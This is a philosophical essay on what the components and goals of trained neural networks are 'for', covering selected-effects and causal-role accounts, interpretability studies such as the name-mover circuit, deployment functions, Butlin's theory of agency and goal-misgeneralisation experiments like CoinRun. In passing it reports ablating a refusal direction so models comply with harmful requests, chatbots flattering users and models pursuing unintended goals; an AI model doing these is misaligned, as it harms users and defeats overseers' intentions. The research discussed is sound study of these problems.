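Most philosophers who have discussed the functions of language models were interested in whether the models represent anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat training as a form of artificial selection. They take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing prediction error, because configurations that reduce this error tend to persist. They argue that training to predict text can also select for tracking the world, because tracking the world is often a good way to predict what people write about it.

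Their main case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without a description of the board or the rules. Its developers trained smaller networks, called probes, to infer the contents of each of the 64 squares from Othello-GPT's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the developers edited the activations to correspond to a different board position, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

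These results concern what the finished network does. The claim that training preserved the weights *because* they kept track of the board is a further one, about the network's history. It is plausible here, since the network received feedback only on its predictions of moves, and telling which moves are legal requires knowing the state of the board. However, training preserves weights, while Goldstein and Levinstein think activations do the representing, and a new game can produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Millikan's derived functions would cover this case too, because the weights that produce the new combination do have a history.

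Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also appeal to history in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, but draw a more limited conclusion. According to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they argue that some models trained only on text have states that refer to things in the world because of their historical and causal relations to those things. Human feedback strengthens this connection, they argue, but some models can have it without feedback in limited domains. They do not claim that the models understand language.

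Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that theories of this kind cannot explain how a system first comes to represent anything. They apply only to states that a system already uses to guide its behavior, and Wu thinks such use is part of what needs explaining. The objection does not apply to functions themselves, since Wu accepts that a selected function requires no prior representation. Components can therefore have functions without representing anything, as hearts do.

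### Directed changes and missing rivals

Mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that should reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but they don't think it matters for theories of content. They say that both processes optimise something, so both give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

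The selected-effects account requires that earlier items actually had the effect in question, and this reply overlooks that requirement. When *w* rose from 1 to 1.8 in the example above, the value 1.8 had not yet had any effect. The slope had only indicated that a higher value would reduce the loss. In this respect, gradient descent is more like an engineer's choice of a part that is predicted to work than like natural selection, which depends on how earlier organisms actually fared.

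A better reply is that training also responds to what a weight does after it changes. Later steps change a new value again if it produces errors, but hardly move it if it works well, because the slope is then close to zero. Because training uses a few examples at a time, it also keeps shifting weights slightly away from good values, and later steps bring them back. This resembles the way selection removes harmful mutations in a species whose members all have hearts. A prediction may explain how a weight first got its value, but the weight's later effects help explain why it kept that value. That is enough for Godfrey-Smith's version of the account, which defines functions by what has recently maintained a trait.

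Natural selection also requires differences between individuals, but gradient descent normally alters a single network that has no offspring. Butlin accepts that the analogy is imperfect here, because selection acts on populations and learning acts on systems. Even if the network after each step counted as the offspring of the one before it, each generation would have only one member, with nothing to outperform. Developers do sometimes choose between rival networks. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* describes an image classifier whose builders tried various architectures and kept the one that performed best. But a choice between whole networks reveals little about what any one component is for.

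On Garson's generalized account, functions can arise without reproduction when some things last longer than others. These things must belong to a population whose members affect one another through their use of common resources, and it is hard to say what those members would be in a network. Individual weights are poor candidates because training changes their values but doesn't remove any weights. The successive values of a single weight can't compete because they don't exist at the same time.

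Mechanisms made of many weights are better candidates. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, scoring 100 per cent on those and poorly on new ones. It then developed a general method that also worked on new examples. The two mechanisms produced the same answers on the training examples until the memorising components disappeared, leaving the general method.

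One could argue that such mechanisms compete for the remaining error. Suppose two units can each supply a missing 4 in the network's output. Once one of them does, the loss is zero and gradient descent stops adjusting the other to supply it. The units therefore affect each other's prospects, as Garson requires. Calling error a resource is a stretch, however, because a unit doesn't need it to persist. Many training procedures also penalise large weights, which tends to shrink redundant mechanisms, but a penalty isn't a shared resource either. Garson's condition may fit a few cases like modular addition, but it doesn't clearly fit the ordinary adjustment of a component that has no rival.

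Shea and Butlin can avoid this problem because they don't require competition. Their position seems better for networks, since Garson's reasons for extending the traditional theory to neurons apply here too. A component that training preserved is there because of what it did, and can still fail to do it, whether or not it had a rival. Its function is then etiological but not, strictly speaking, a selected effect. However, this position can't exclude Boorse's leak or the stones on the beach on the grounds that they don't compete, so it has to exclude them by appealing to what is special about learning.

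### By-products

Gradient descent adjusts weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, but every change can also affect what the network does with other inputs. Some features of a trained network are therefore by-products, like the redness of hearts. A capacity isn't a by-product just because nobody intended it. GPT-3 can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although its developers never explicitly trained it to do this. Continuing a pattern often helps predict text, so training may well have favoured this capacity.

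Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a harder case. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the activations colour words produce in some language models are arranged roughly as the colours are, so that the activations for "violet" and "turquoise" differ in somewhat the way the colours do. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so training may have favoured a match with patterns of word use, and the match with the colours may be a by-product. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the models represent colours, though that is the obvious interpretation.

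This is Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for, and Williams proposes an experiment to apply it. Researchers would look for cases where the facts and the patterns of word use differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". They would then alter the activations to match first the facts and then the word patterns, and see which change improved performance more. In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment. They found that shifting the activations for a city away from its true location made two models worse at naming its country. But they didn't test the rival explanation from word patterns, and they scored the models on whether their answers were true, although training had rewarded only probable answers.

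Even the full experiment would show only what the finished network's performance depends on. To find out what training favoured, researchers could repeat the experiment on copies of the network saved during training, or retrain the network on text in which one pattern occurs without the other. Claims about selection are therefore at least easier to test in networks than in zebras, whose evolution nobody can rerun.

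Neuroscientists often train a network on a task and treat it as a model of how the brain does the same task. An image classifier that Elber-Dorozko describes, for example, predicted about half of the variation in the activity of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. She argues that such comparisons often wrongly assume that the brain's ability was itself the target of an optimising process. Someone seeing a light bulb for the first time might explain its heat by comparing it with a radiator, and miss that its mechanism is for producing light. Similarly, human chess playing relies on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

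Some abilities that aren't by-products are still too narrow to have been optimised separately. Telling zebras from tigers helped our ancestors survive, so Elber-Dorozko allows that it is a function on the selected-effects account. But the ability didn't evolve separately from the rest of their vision. A network trained only to tell the two animals apart might just check whether an animal is black and white. People can't rely on that check because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards.

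Her argument is about brains, but it also applies to network components. AlexNet can tell pandas from zebras, though no part of its training was about that pair alone. Finding a unit that responds differently to the two doesn't show that the unit's function is to separate them. Its function may be to detect stripes, which help with many categories. The loss doesn't show which function the unit has, because it is a single score for the whole network, just as the jaw of Amundson and Lauder's fish has one biological role that all its muscles share.

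Unlike a history of selection for a jaw, training provides a separate slope for each weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss if the other weights stayed the same. The slope is good evidence that each weight makes its own contribution, but not of what that contribution is or which weights belong together in one component.

### Successive stages of training

If training fixes functions, a language model that went through several kinds of training may have gained different functions at each stage. Williams argues this about the tasks of whole models. Following Shea, he takes a system's successful outcomes to be those that helped stabilise its behaviour. Pretraining stabilises a tendency to continue text in probable ways, and does nothing to discourage the most probable continuation if it is false. In training from human feedback, by contrast, people reject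 answers because they are false or unhelpful. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion.

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is right by the standard of pretraining, since most people would do the same. On Williams's view, the same answer is a failure if human feedback has given the model the task of answering truthfully.

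Williams's account of this second stage may be too generous. Raters who hadn't heard the news would also approve of "Warsaw". Raters favour answers that seem true to them, which usually are true. The history of feedback may not settle whether the model's task is to give true answers or to satisfy raters. This is the same sort of question as whether the frog's reflex is for catching flies or small dark things.

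The task of the whole model also doesn't determine what each component is for. Williams discusses work by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that some models turn a country's name into that of its capital by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. When the researchers added the list that produces "Warsaw" from "Poland" where the model was about to output "China", the output tended to shift towards "Beijing", though the addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. In a model with only pretraining, this mechanism might be for finding the actual capital, as a step towards probable text, or it might equally be for finding whichever city people tend to mention with the country. Williams thinks training from human feedback gives more reason to expect mechanisms that track the facts, but he leaves it to experiments to show which ones do.

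Suppose the mechanism developed in pretraining and the model was then fine-tuned. If fine-tuning changed the mechanism because it was giving false answers, fine-tuning helps to explain its present form, and giving true answers is plausibly its function. Fine-tuning might instead leave the mechanism's weights unchanged, even though raters often asked about capitals. On Godfrey-Smith's version of the selected-effects account, the mechanism could still acquire a new function, because false answers would have led to changes. On a theory that looks to the mechanism's origin, its function is still whatever it was in pretraining. The two theories disagree in the same way about a gene that spread for one reason and persists for another.

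If nobody asked about capitals during fine-tuning, the later feedback is no reason to assign the mechanism a new function. The mechanism may have survived only because nothing disturbed it, like the wing pattern of Kitcher's moths. Once developers release a model with fixed weights, every component persists in this way, because errors no longer change the weights. Butlin holds that a system can remain an agent after its training ends, since its outputs still result from what it learned. By the same reasoning, its components could keep their functions, but then a component could have a function without feedback continuing to maintain it.

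## Functions read from a network's present workings or its use

Researchers usually assign functions to a network's components without looking at its training. They disable or alter a component of the trained network, measure how the output changes, and describe what the component contributes to something the network can do. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, is close to what Cummins meant by functional analysis. Networks are well suited to this kind of analysis because researchers can read and change any activation and rerun the same input as often as they like.

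### Information and use

A component's activity may correlate with something in the input without affecting the output. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four claims about an internal state: that it carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that its format makes it easy for later stages to use, and that they do use it. A rat looking for food in a maze may have brain states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find food. The signals leaving its retina carry useful information about nearby objects, but its brain has to process those signals further before the rat can act on the information. A state could also carry useful information in a convenient format and still have no effect on behaviour.

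Probes like those for Othello-GPT test whether information is present and how easily a simple program can extract it. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to intervene. The crudest intervention, zero ablation, sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over similar inputs. Suppose a component outputs 10 for every input, and later layers depend on that constant. Setting the output to zero may stop the network from working, while replacing it with its average changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the component helps the network run at all but doesn't help it tell one input from another. As in Cummins's account, the component's contribution depends on which capacity one is trying to explain.

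### A circuit for finding a name

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described one of the best-known examples in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, and gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary".

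A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A word that scores *d* higher than another is *e^d* times as probable. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name scored 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability. The right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make a further group, the "name movers", attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of whatever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the name given to a name mover was among its five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than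 20 per cent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues tested the whole explanation by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing unrelated names. The remaining 26 heads still gave the right name a lead of about 3.1, or 87 per cent of the original. This is good evidence that these heads produce most of the lead, though the analysis doesn't account for the other 13 per cent.

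The result fits Cummins's definition closely. A name mover has the function of copying a name, relative to an analysis of how GPT-2 small completes these sentences. The analysis breaks one ability down into simpler ones that must happen in order, since other heads have to find the repeated name before the name movers can avoid copying "John". The analysis doesn't mention training, and it holds even though nobody uses GPT-2 small to finish sentences about Mary and John.

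### When other heads take over

When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main name mover heads together, the correct name's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little until then began to copy the name instead. Someone who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that name movers hardly matter. Researchers can guard against this error by measuring what each head adds to the final scores in the intact network, or by disabling groups of heads as well as single ones.

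On a causal-role account, these reserve heads have the function of backing up the name movers, relative to the network's capacity to withstand damage, much as the reserve species in Samoa's forests help them withstand storms. Whether training favoured the heads for this is a separate question. Many training procedures use dropout, which disables parts of the network at random and so could favour such reserves. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

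Part of the compensation seems to be a side effect of how the model avoids repeating words. The circuit includes two heads that lower the score of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined one of them across ordinary text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers are about to repeat a word that has already occurred, this head lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. Repeating a word is often a mistake, so the head improves the model's predictions overall, but it makes them worse in the sentences about Mary, where repeating a name is correct. If researchers disable the name movers, "Mary" is pushed up less strongly, so this head pushes it down less, and the name loses less of its lead than one would expect. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of the compensation on a narrow task to this mechanism.

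So an attention head can compensate for damage without having compensation as its function, and a useful head can look harmful in a study of one task. The causal-role account allows both descriptions of the head because they concern different capacities. But an unqualified claim about *the* function of the head needs evidence from much more than one kind of sentence.

More recent methods often work with features, which are interpretable patterns of activity, instead of whole heads. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace how features affect one another (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". Replacing these with features for California changed the answer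 to "Sacramento".

The substitute model might compute the same answer differently, so the researchers also intervened on the original model. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Functions found this way may therefore be typical only of behaviour that is easy to trace.

### What the finished network may conceal

*Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), by the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra, criticises the habit of studying networks only after training. Some structures may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because they did something early in training that the network no longer needs. Others may be side effects that were never useful. There is some reason to expect vestigial structures in language models, because early in training the models mostly reproduce short runs of words that often occur together,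 and only later show more of the structure of language. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Saphra still thinks AI makes sense only in the light of gradient descent, a line adapted from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark about biology and evolution.

In one of Saphra's examples, researchers found that words closely linked in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar activations in some language models. The models might group words by grammar, or they might only have learned which words often occur together, since grammatically close words such as "football" and "match" often do. Saphra thinks the way some models develop supports the first explanation. They learn local patterns first, and they learn connections between distant words more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

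She met the problem in her own research too. Her team had fine-tuned text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. The finished classifiers alone couldn't show whether the clusters were different solutions or whether one just contained slower learners that would eventually join the other. Copies saved during training showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some models did move to the better one.

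In these examples, history is mainly evidence about what a network does or how it came to do it. A defender of causal roles can accept Saphra's advice to examine saved copies without agreeing that history determines function. Saphra also concedes that causal claims require interventions, and that history is unnecessary for some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property.

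Her argument is strongest where ablation gives an ambiguous result. If disabling a component changes nothing, the component may be a leftover, or other components may have taken over from it. Disabling several components together can sometimes distinguish these cases. Repeating the ablation on earlier copies of the network could also show that the component once mattered and when it stopped mattering.

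Examining only a finished network can miss how its parts affected training, as later research illustrates. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues, 2023) studies a language model in which some heads come to attend to grammatically related words. It reports that this pattern appears abruptly and that the model's grammatical abilities develop soon afterwards. Preventing the pattern from forming harmed those abilities, but suppressing it only briefly improved the final model, apparently because the pattern competes with other useful ones. An ablation at the end of training could show that the heads help with grammar, but not that they had hindered the development of other useful patterns.

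A component's role can also change. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, while other heads encode the task that a series of examples illustrates. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on the task-encoding heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had begun as induction heads and, like feathers, took on a new role. A theory based on their origin would therefore assign them a different function from a theory based on what has recently maintained them.

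In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models often kept the same general method for a task even when different heads took over its steps. A name mover in the finished model may therefore have taken over the job from another head. In that case, the history of the job explains why the model has name movers better than the head's own history does, and a selected-effects theorist would have to say which history fixes the head's function.

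### Functions that people confer

Accounts of function based on ablation or training history leave out what people want a network for. On the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as standard, an artefact is an object intentionally made for some purpose, and a chatbot seems to qualify. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists four views of what determines an artefact's function: its causal roles, its history of selection and use, what its designers intend, and what its users do with it.

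Intentions are harder to apply to a network's components. A watchmaker fits a spring because she believes it will drive the hands. The engineers who trained GPT-2 had no beliefs about name movers, which Wang and colleagues described more than three years after the model's release. According to a later critic's summary, Clint Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

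This argument concerns only intended functions, so it doesn't exclude functions that come from training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* uses those functions to explain how language models can refer to things. The argument also allows a whole network to have an intended function, and it may stop applying to a component once people understand that component. If a developer reads about name movers and keeps them in a new model because they copy names, the developer has the belief that was missing.

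The critic's reply is in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a philosophy conference in June 2026, which carries no author's name. (Metasemantics asks what gives words or internal states their content.) The abstract outlines an account of "deployment functions" at two levels:

- A whole AI system has the deployment function of doing *X* if agents design, deploy or use it to do *X*.
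- A component has the deployment function of doing *F* if, by doing *F*, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

Only the first level requires intentions. Roman marine concrete, for example, is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. On this account, the minerals therefore had the function of forming these structures. Similarly, an attention head in a chatbot could have the function of copying names even if nobody who built or used the chatbot had heard of attention heads.

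This is a good answer to Hurshman, since people can want a result without knowing what produces it. It resembles Kitcher's treatment of the lucky screw, which had a function because the whole machine was designed. But an etiological account could give the minerals the same function if builders kept using the recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, since the minerals would then have helped to preserve the recipe. The concrete therefore doesn't show that history is irrelevant. The two accounts differ over the first harbour, where the minerals would have a deployment function before any harbour had proved durable.

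A chatbot's deployment function can also determine whether its task is to give true answers or to satisfy raters when the history of feedback does not. If people deploy the chatbot to answer factual questions, an out-of-date answer is a failure on this account, even if raters approved of it.

### Malfunction and the purposes of research

*Doing without etiological functions* claims that its account, unlike Cummins's, allows for malfunction. The whole system is supposed to do what people deploy it to do, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution has malfunctioned and is not just playing a different causal role. A component that is supposed to carry information about something can also misrepresent it.

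The standard for the whole system is clear enough, but the definition for components doesn't account for malfunction. It assigns a component the function of doing *F* if the component contributes by doing *F*. A head that no longer copies names doesn't contribute in that way, so the definition, taken literally, gives it no such function to fail at. The word "characteristic" suggests comparing what the head does now with what it usually does, or with what the same head does in an undamaged copy of the network. The comparison with a copy can be exact because copies of a network, unlike hearts, can be identical. Neither comparison helps with a component that has never worked in any copy. People might still complain that the chatbot fails, but they would need some other reason to blame a particular component.

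The author also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability better than etiological ones. Researchers want to predict failures and build models that serve people better, so they ask how components contribute to the tasks people now use a model for. This is true of much of the work, but not all. Wang and colleagues chose their task because they could measure it, and their explanation holds whether or not anyone wants the task done. Researchers may also study how a model does something that nobody wants it to do. Causal roles alone cover those cases, and deployment functions add a standard of success where a model's use provides one.

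### Disagreement and changes of use

Under the definition, a system has a deployment function if agents design, deploy *or* use it for something. This leaves open whose purpose counts when those agents disagree. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues give an example in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In 13 openly available chat models, they found a direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

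For a developer who deploys such a model as a safe assistant, the direction has the function of preventing harmful answers. It contributes nothing to the purpose of a user who wants help with a computer virus. If the model refuses that request, it succeeds by the developer's standard but fails by the user's, and the definition seems to make both standards genuine.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues against making an artefact's function depend on its maker's intentions, which counts against giving priority to the designers. Designers may also disagree among themselves, and they often consult users and manufacturers. *Doing Things with Things* points out that anyone who bases function on intention therefore needs an account of collective intentions. It is simpler to say for whom a component has its function. Malfunction is then also relative, but to what people are trying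 to do with the system and not just to what an investigator finds interesting.

Functions that depend on a network's use can change while the network stays the same. If a company stops using a model to answer factual questions and sells it for writing fantasy novels, a mechanism that retrieves real capital cities may lose its function. Two companies could run identical copies for different purposes, and corresponding components would then have different functions even though they work the same way and have the same training history. Researchers could not detect the difference by ablating components or examining training records.

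Some new uses may count more than others toward a thing's function. Legal philosophers who discuss whether laws are artefacts distinguish a design function from a use function, and *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes that a use function can become a thing's proper function over time. On that view, an established practice of using a chatbot in a new way could change what it is for, though one person's odd use would not.

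In *Artifacts and intervention* (2023), Hurshman also looks beyond individual users in his own theory of artefacts. He proposes that an artefact's functions are the effects that help its kind persist, and he wants function claims to guide people who use a technology or try to correct its unwanted effects. Suppose customers keep paying for a type of chatbot largely because it flatters them. Flattery would then seem to be one of its functions, even if its developers never wanted it and its users would deny wanting it. Removing the flattery would not make the chatbot better at its current functions, and it might drive customers to a rival that still flattered them.

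## When training history and current behaviour indicate different goals

A chatbot can have the function of answering questions without having any goal of its own. Goals belong to whole systems, and a network may have no goal even if all its parts have functions. To decide whether a trained system has goals, and which ones, philosophers again have to choose between its history and its present dispositions. In several experiments, these two criteria lead to different answers.

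### Learning from later consequences

Butlin gives a historical answer. He starts from Dretske's theory of agency, on which a system acts when it has learned to produce some output in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with something outside the system. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. But AlexNet's learned response to its "panda" pattern also meets it, even though AlexNet only labels pictures and isn't pursuing anything.

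Butlin therefore adds a requirement about what the learning responds to. On his view a system has goals, and is an agent, if and only if:

- learning helps to explain why it gives different outputs to different inputs; and
- the learning process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

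DQN, the system that learned Atari games, meets the second condition because of the middle term in its error formula, *R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)*. That term adds the value of the situation an action leads to. In the earlier example, opening a door scored nothing but led to a key worth 10. With *γ* at 0.9, the estimate for opening the door settles at 9. Suppose the first room also contains a coin that scores 3 and ends the game. The estimate for taking the coin settles at 3, so the system learns to leave it and open the door. Without the middle term, the estimate for the door would settle at 0, and the system would take the coin. AlexNet's training has no such term.

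Other methods meet the condition without this formula. In one, the system plays many complete games, averages the total reward that followed each action, and prefers the actions with the higher averages. A planning program that gets a complete model of its world from a programmer doesn't qualify, because it hasn't learned anything. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't qualify either, because its choices never change the situation it faces next. This last exclusion is the least convincing, since the program does learn to keep its winnings high over a long series of choices, and it isn't obvious why having a goal should also require choices that change the situation.

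### The imitator

Suppose someone records the moves that DQN makes in a game and uses supervised learning to train a second network to make the same move on the same screen. If the training succeeds, the two systems play identically. Butlin says that only DQN has a goal. DQN learned from what its moves led to, whereas the imitator learned only from whether its moves matched the recording. The usefulness of a move explains the imitator's behaviour only indirectly, by explaining how the training data arose. Butlin accepts that, in general, a duplicate without the right history, such as Swampman, would not be an agent at first.

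An account based on present dispositions doesn't distinguish DQN from an imitator that matches it on every screen. If something blocks the usual path to the key, DQN may find another way round, and the imitator will do the same. Both are equally plastic and persistent, so on Nagel's account they have the same goal. A real imitator would learn from a limited set of recordings and might play badly on screens that DQN seldom reached, but it would still have a goal.

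Butlin considers basing agency on what happens just before an output, such as reasoning about which output to produce. He objects that DQN and AlexNet both do little such reasoning, so the proposal can't explain the difference between them. This is a good objection to a test based on reasoning, but Nagel's test is based on how a system responds to disturbances. DQN can compensate for a blocked path, while AlexNet has no result to bring about over a series of outputs.

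A historical account can still allow that the imitator has inherited something from DQN. The imitator's dispositions seem to be copies in Millikan's sense, because they would have been different if DQN had made different moves. If copies can inherit functions, the imitator's move towards the door may still have the function of reaching the key. Butlin's account is about goals rather than the functions of single moves, but Butlin would need a further reason to claim that copying preserves one but not the other.

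### Language models since 2022

Butlin applied his account to language models in 2022, and his verdict concerned those trained only to predict text, such as the original GPT-3. During that training a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, so it can't learn to produce a word for the sake of what it makes possible. This is easy to miss because, when people use the model, each new word joins the input for the next one. An ability to steer the text would then help, but the training wouldn't have taught it. Butlin mentioned that developers had fine-tuned InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, by reinforcement learning, but he didn't say whether this made it an agent.

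*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers now supplement human feedback with feedback from other AI models and with "verifiable rewards", where an automatic checker scores the result of a mathematical or coding task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic as having used reinforcement learning on programming problems and other tasks. A model that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again affects its own later inputs. If a reward at the end changes how it carries out the whole sequence, its training seems to meet both of Butlin's conditions. His 2022 verdict therefore doesn't extend to such models.

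### Optimised by history or by structure

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski names the two ways of judging cases like the imitator. Something is *historically optimised* if an optimiser, such as natural selection or a designer, made it the way it is. It is *structurally optimised* if one can predict its features well by supposing they serve some end, whatever produced them. For example, a chess grandmaster's moves are easier to predict if one supposes she wants to win. The imitator is historically optimised for matching another player's moves, but structurally optimised for a high score.

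Demski is mainly interested in meaning. He points out that gas particles somewhere in the universe must at some moment spell out "1+1=2". The historical sense excludes this coincidence, while the structural sense seems to count it as meaningful, because the hypothesis that the gas contains a message predicts that patch well at that moment. But if every purpose comes from an earlier optimiser, as in the historical sense, something has to start the series. The structural sense avoids this problem. He thinks either sense is a reasonable choice, but warns that there are many more than two notions of optimisation and that he hasn't surveyed the literature.

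The gas example is less of a problem for goals than for meaning, because a test for goals depends on how a system behaves over time and after disturbances, and the pattern in the gas would disperse almost at once. A robot that assembled itself by chance and kept finding its way to a charger would pass the test, and many people would agree that it had a goal.

### Two weights and one target

A small calculation shows why a history of feedback can leave open what a network has learned to respond to. Suppose a network has two inputs and two weights, and its output is *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*. In every training example both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. The loss is the square of the error:

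*(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²*

The slope is the same for both weights, 2(*w₁ + w₂* − 1), so gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts and the difference between them stays constant. Gradient descent stops when the weights add up to 1.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

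Both networks fit the training examples perfectly and differ only when one input appears without the other. The second network relies mostly on the first input, but training added 0.1 to each of its weights, and the rest of the larger weight was there from the start. The loss fixed only the sum of the weights, so it does not determine which input the network was trained to track. Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" doesn't help, because both inputs contributed equally to every reduction in the loss.

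Training the network to also output 1 for the input (1, 0) would remove the ambiguity, because *w₁* would then have to be 1 and *w₂* would have to be 0, and gradient descent would reach those values from either starting point. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for situations in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not outside it. It argues that training in such an environment may produce a system that keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal.

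### Coins, cheese and keys

This outcome is called goal misgeneralisation, and the first experiments to demonstrate it used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the reward used in training the "intended objective" and the reward that a system appears to pursue in new conditions its "behavioural objective". Their best-known test used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end.

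When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents go for it far more reliably. This is the same remedy as adding the input (1, 0) in the two-weight example.

A character running to the right sometimes touches the coin by accident, so touching it is poor evidence of pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents scored nearly the same when the coin was invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), another replication, reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 per cent, and suggests that the difference might just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. However, Langosco and colleagues found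 that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

Several goals besides "reach the right-hand end" could explain this behaviour, such as "reach the end wall". Langosco and colleagues tested that alternative by letting the character pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall. The system learned from both parts together, yet this part tracked a place while the part that chooses moves tracked a direction. Anyone who attributes a goal to the whole system has to decide which part to go by, and an account based on the system's overall behaviour uses the part that chooses moves.

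Other games separated other pairs of goals. Mice trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, agents scored only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

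Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a misdirected system from an incompetent one. They compare how well two hypotheses predict a system's path: that it is heading for some goal, or that it is following a fixed rule such as "turn left at a wall". This is close to Demski's structural sense of optimisation. On simulated paths across a grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading reliably for the wrong square had a goal, but only about 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a familiar route. The researchers constructed these paths to fit each description, so the result shows that the method works on clear cases. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes impractical in complex environments.

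### Beyond video games and reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues extended the idea to any system that learns. They say that behaviour in a setting is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well there, even if the system has no inner representation of the goal or desire to reach it. On this definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour, and which goals fit can change from one setting to another. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could have pursued the intended goal with a little adjustment, which excludes systems that lack the ability.

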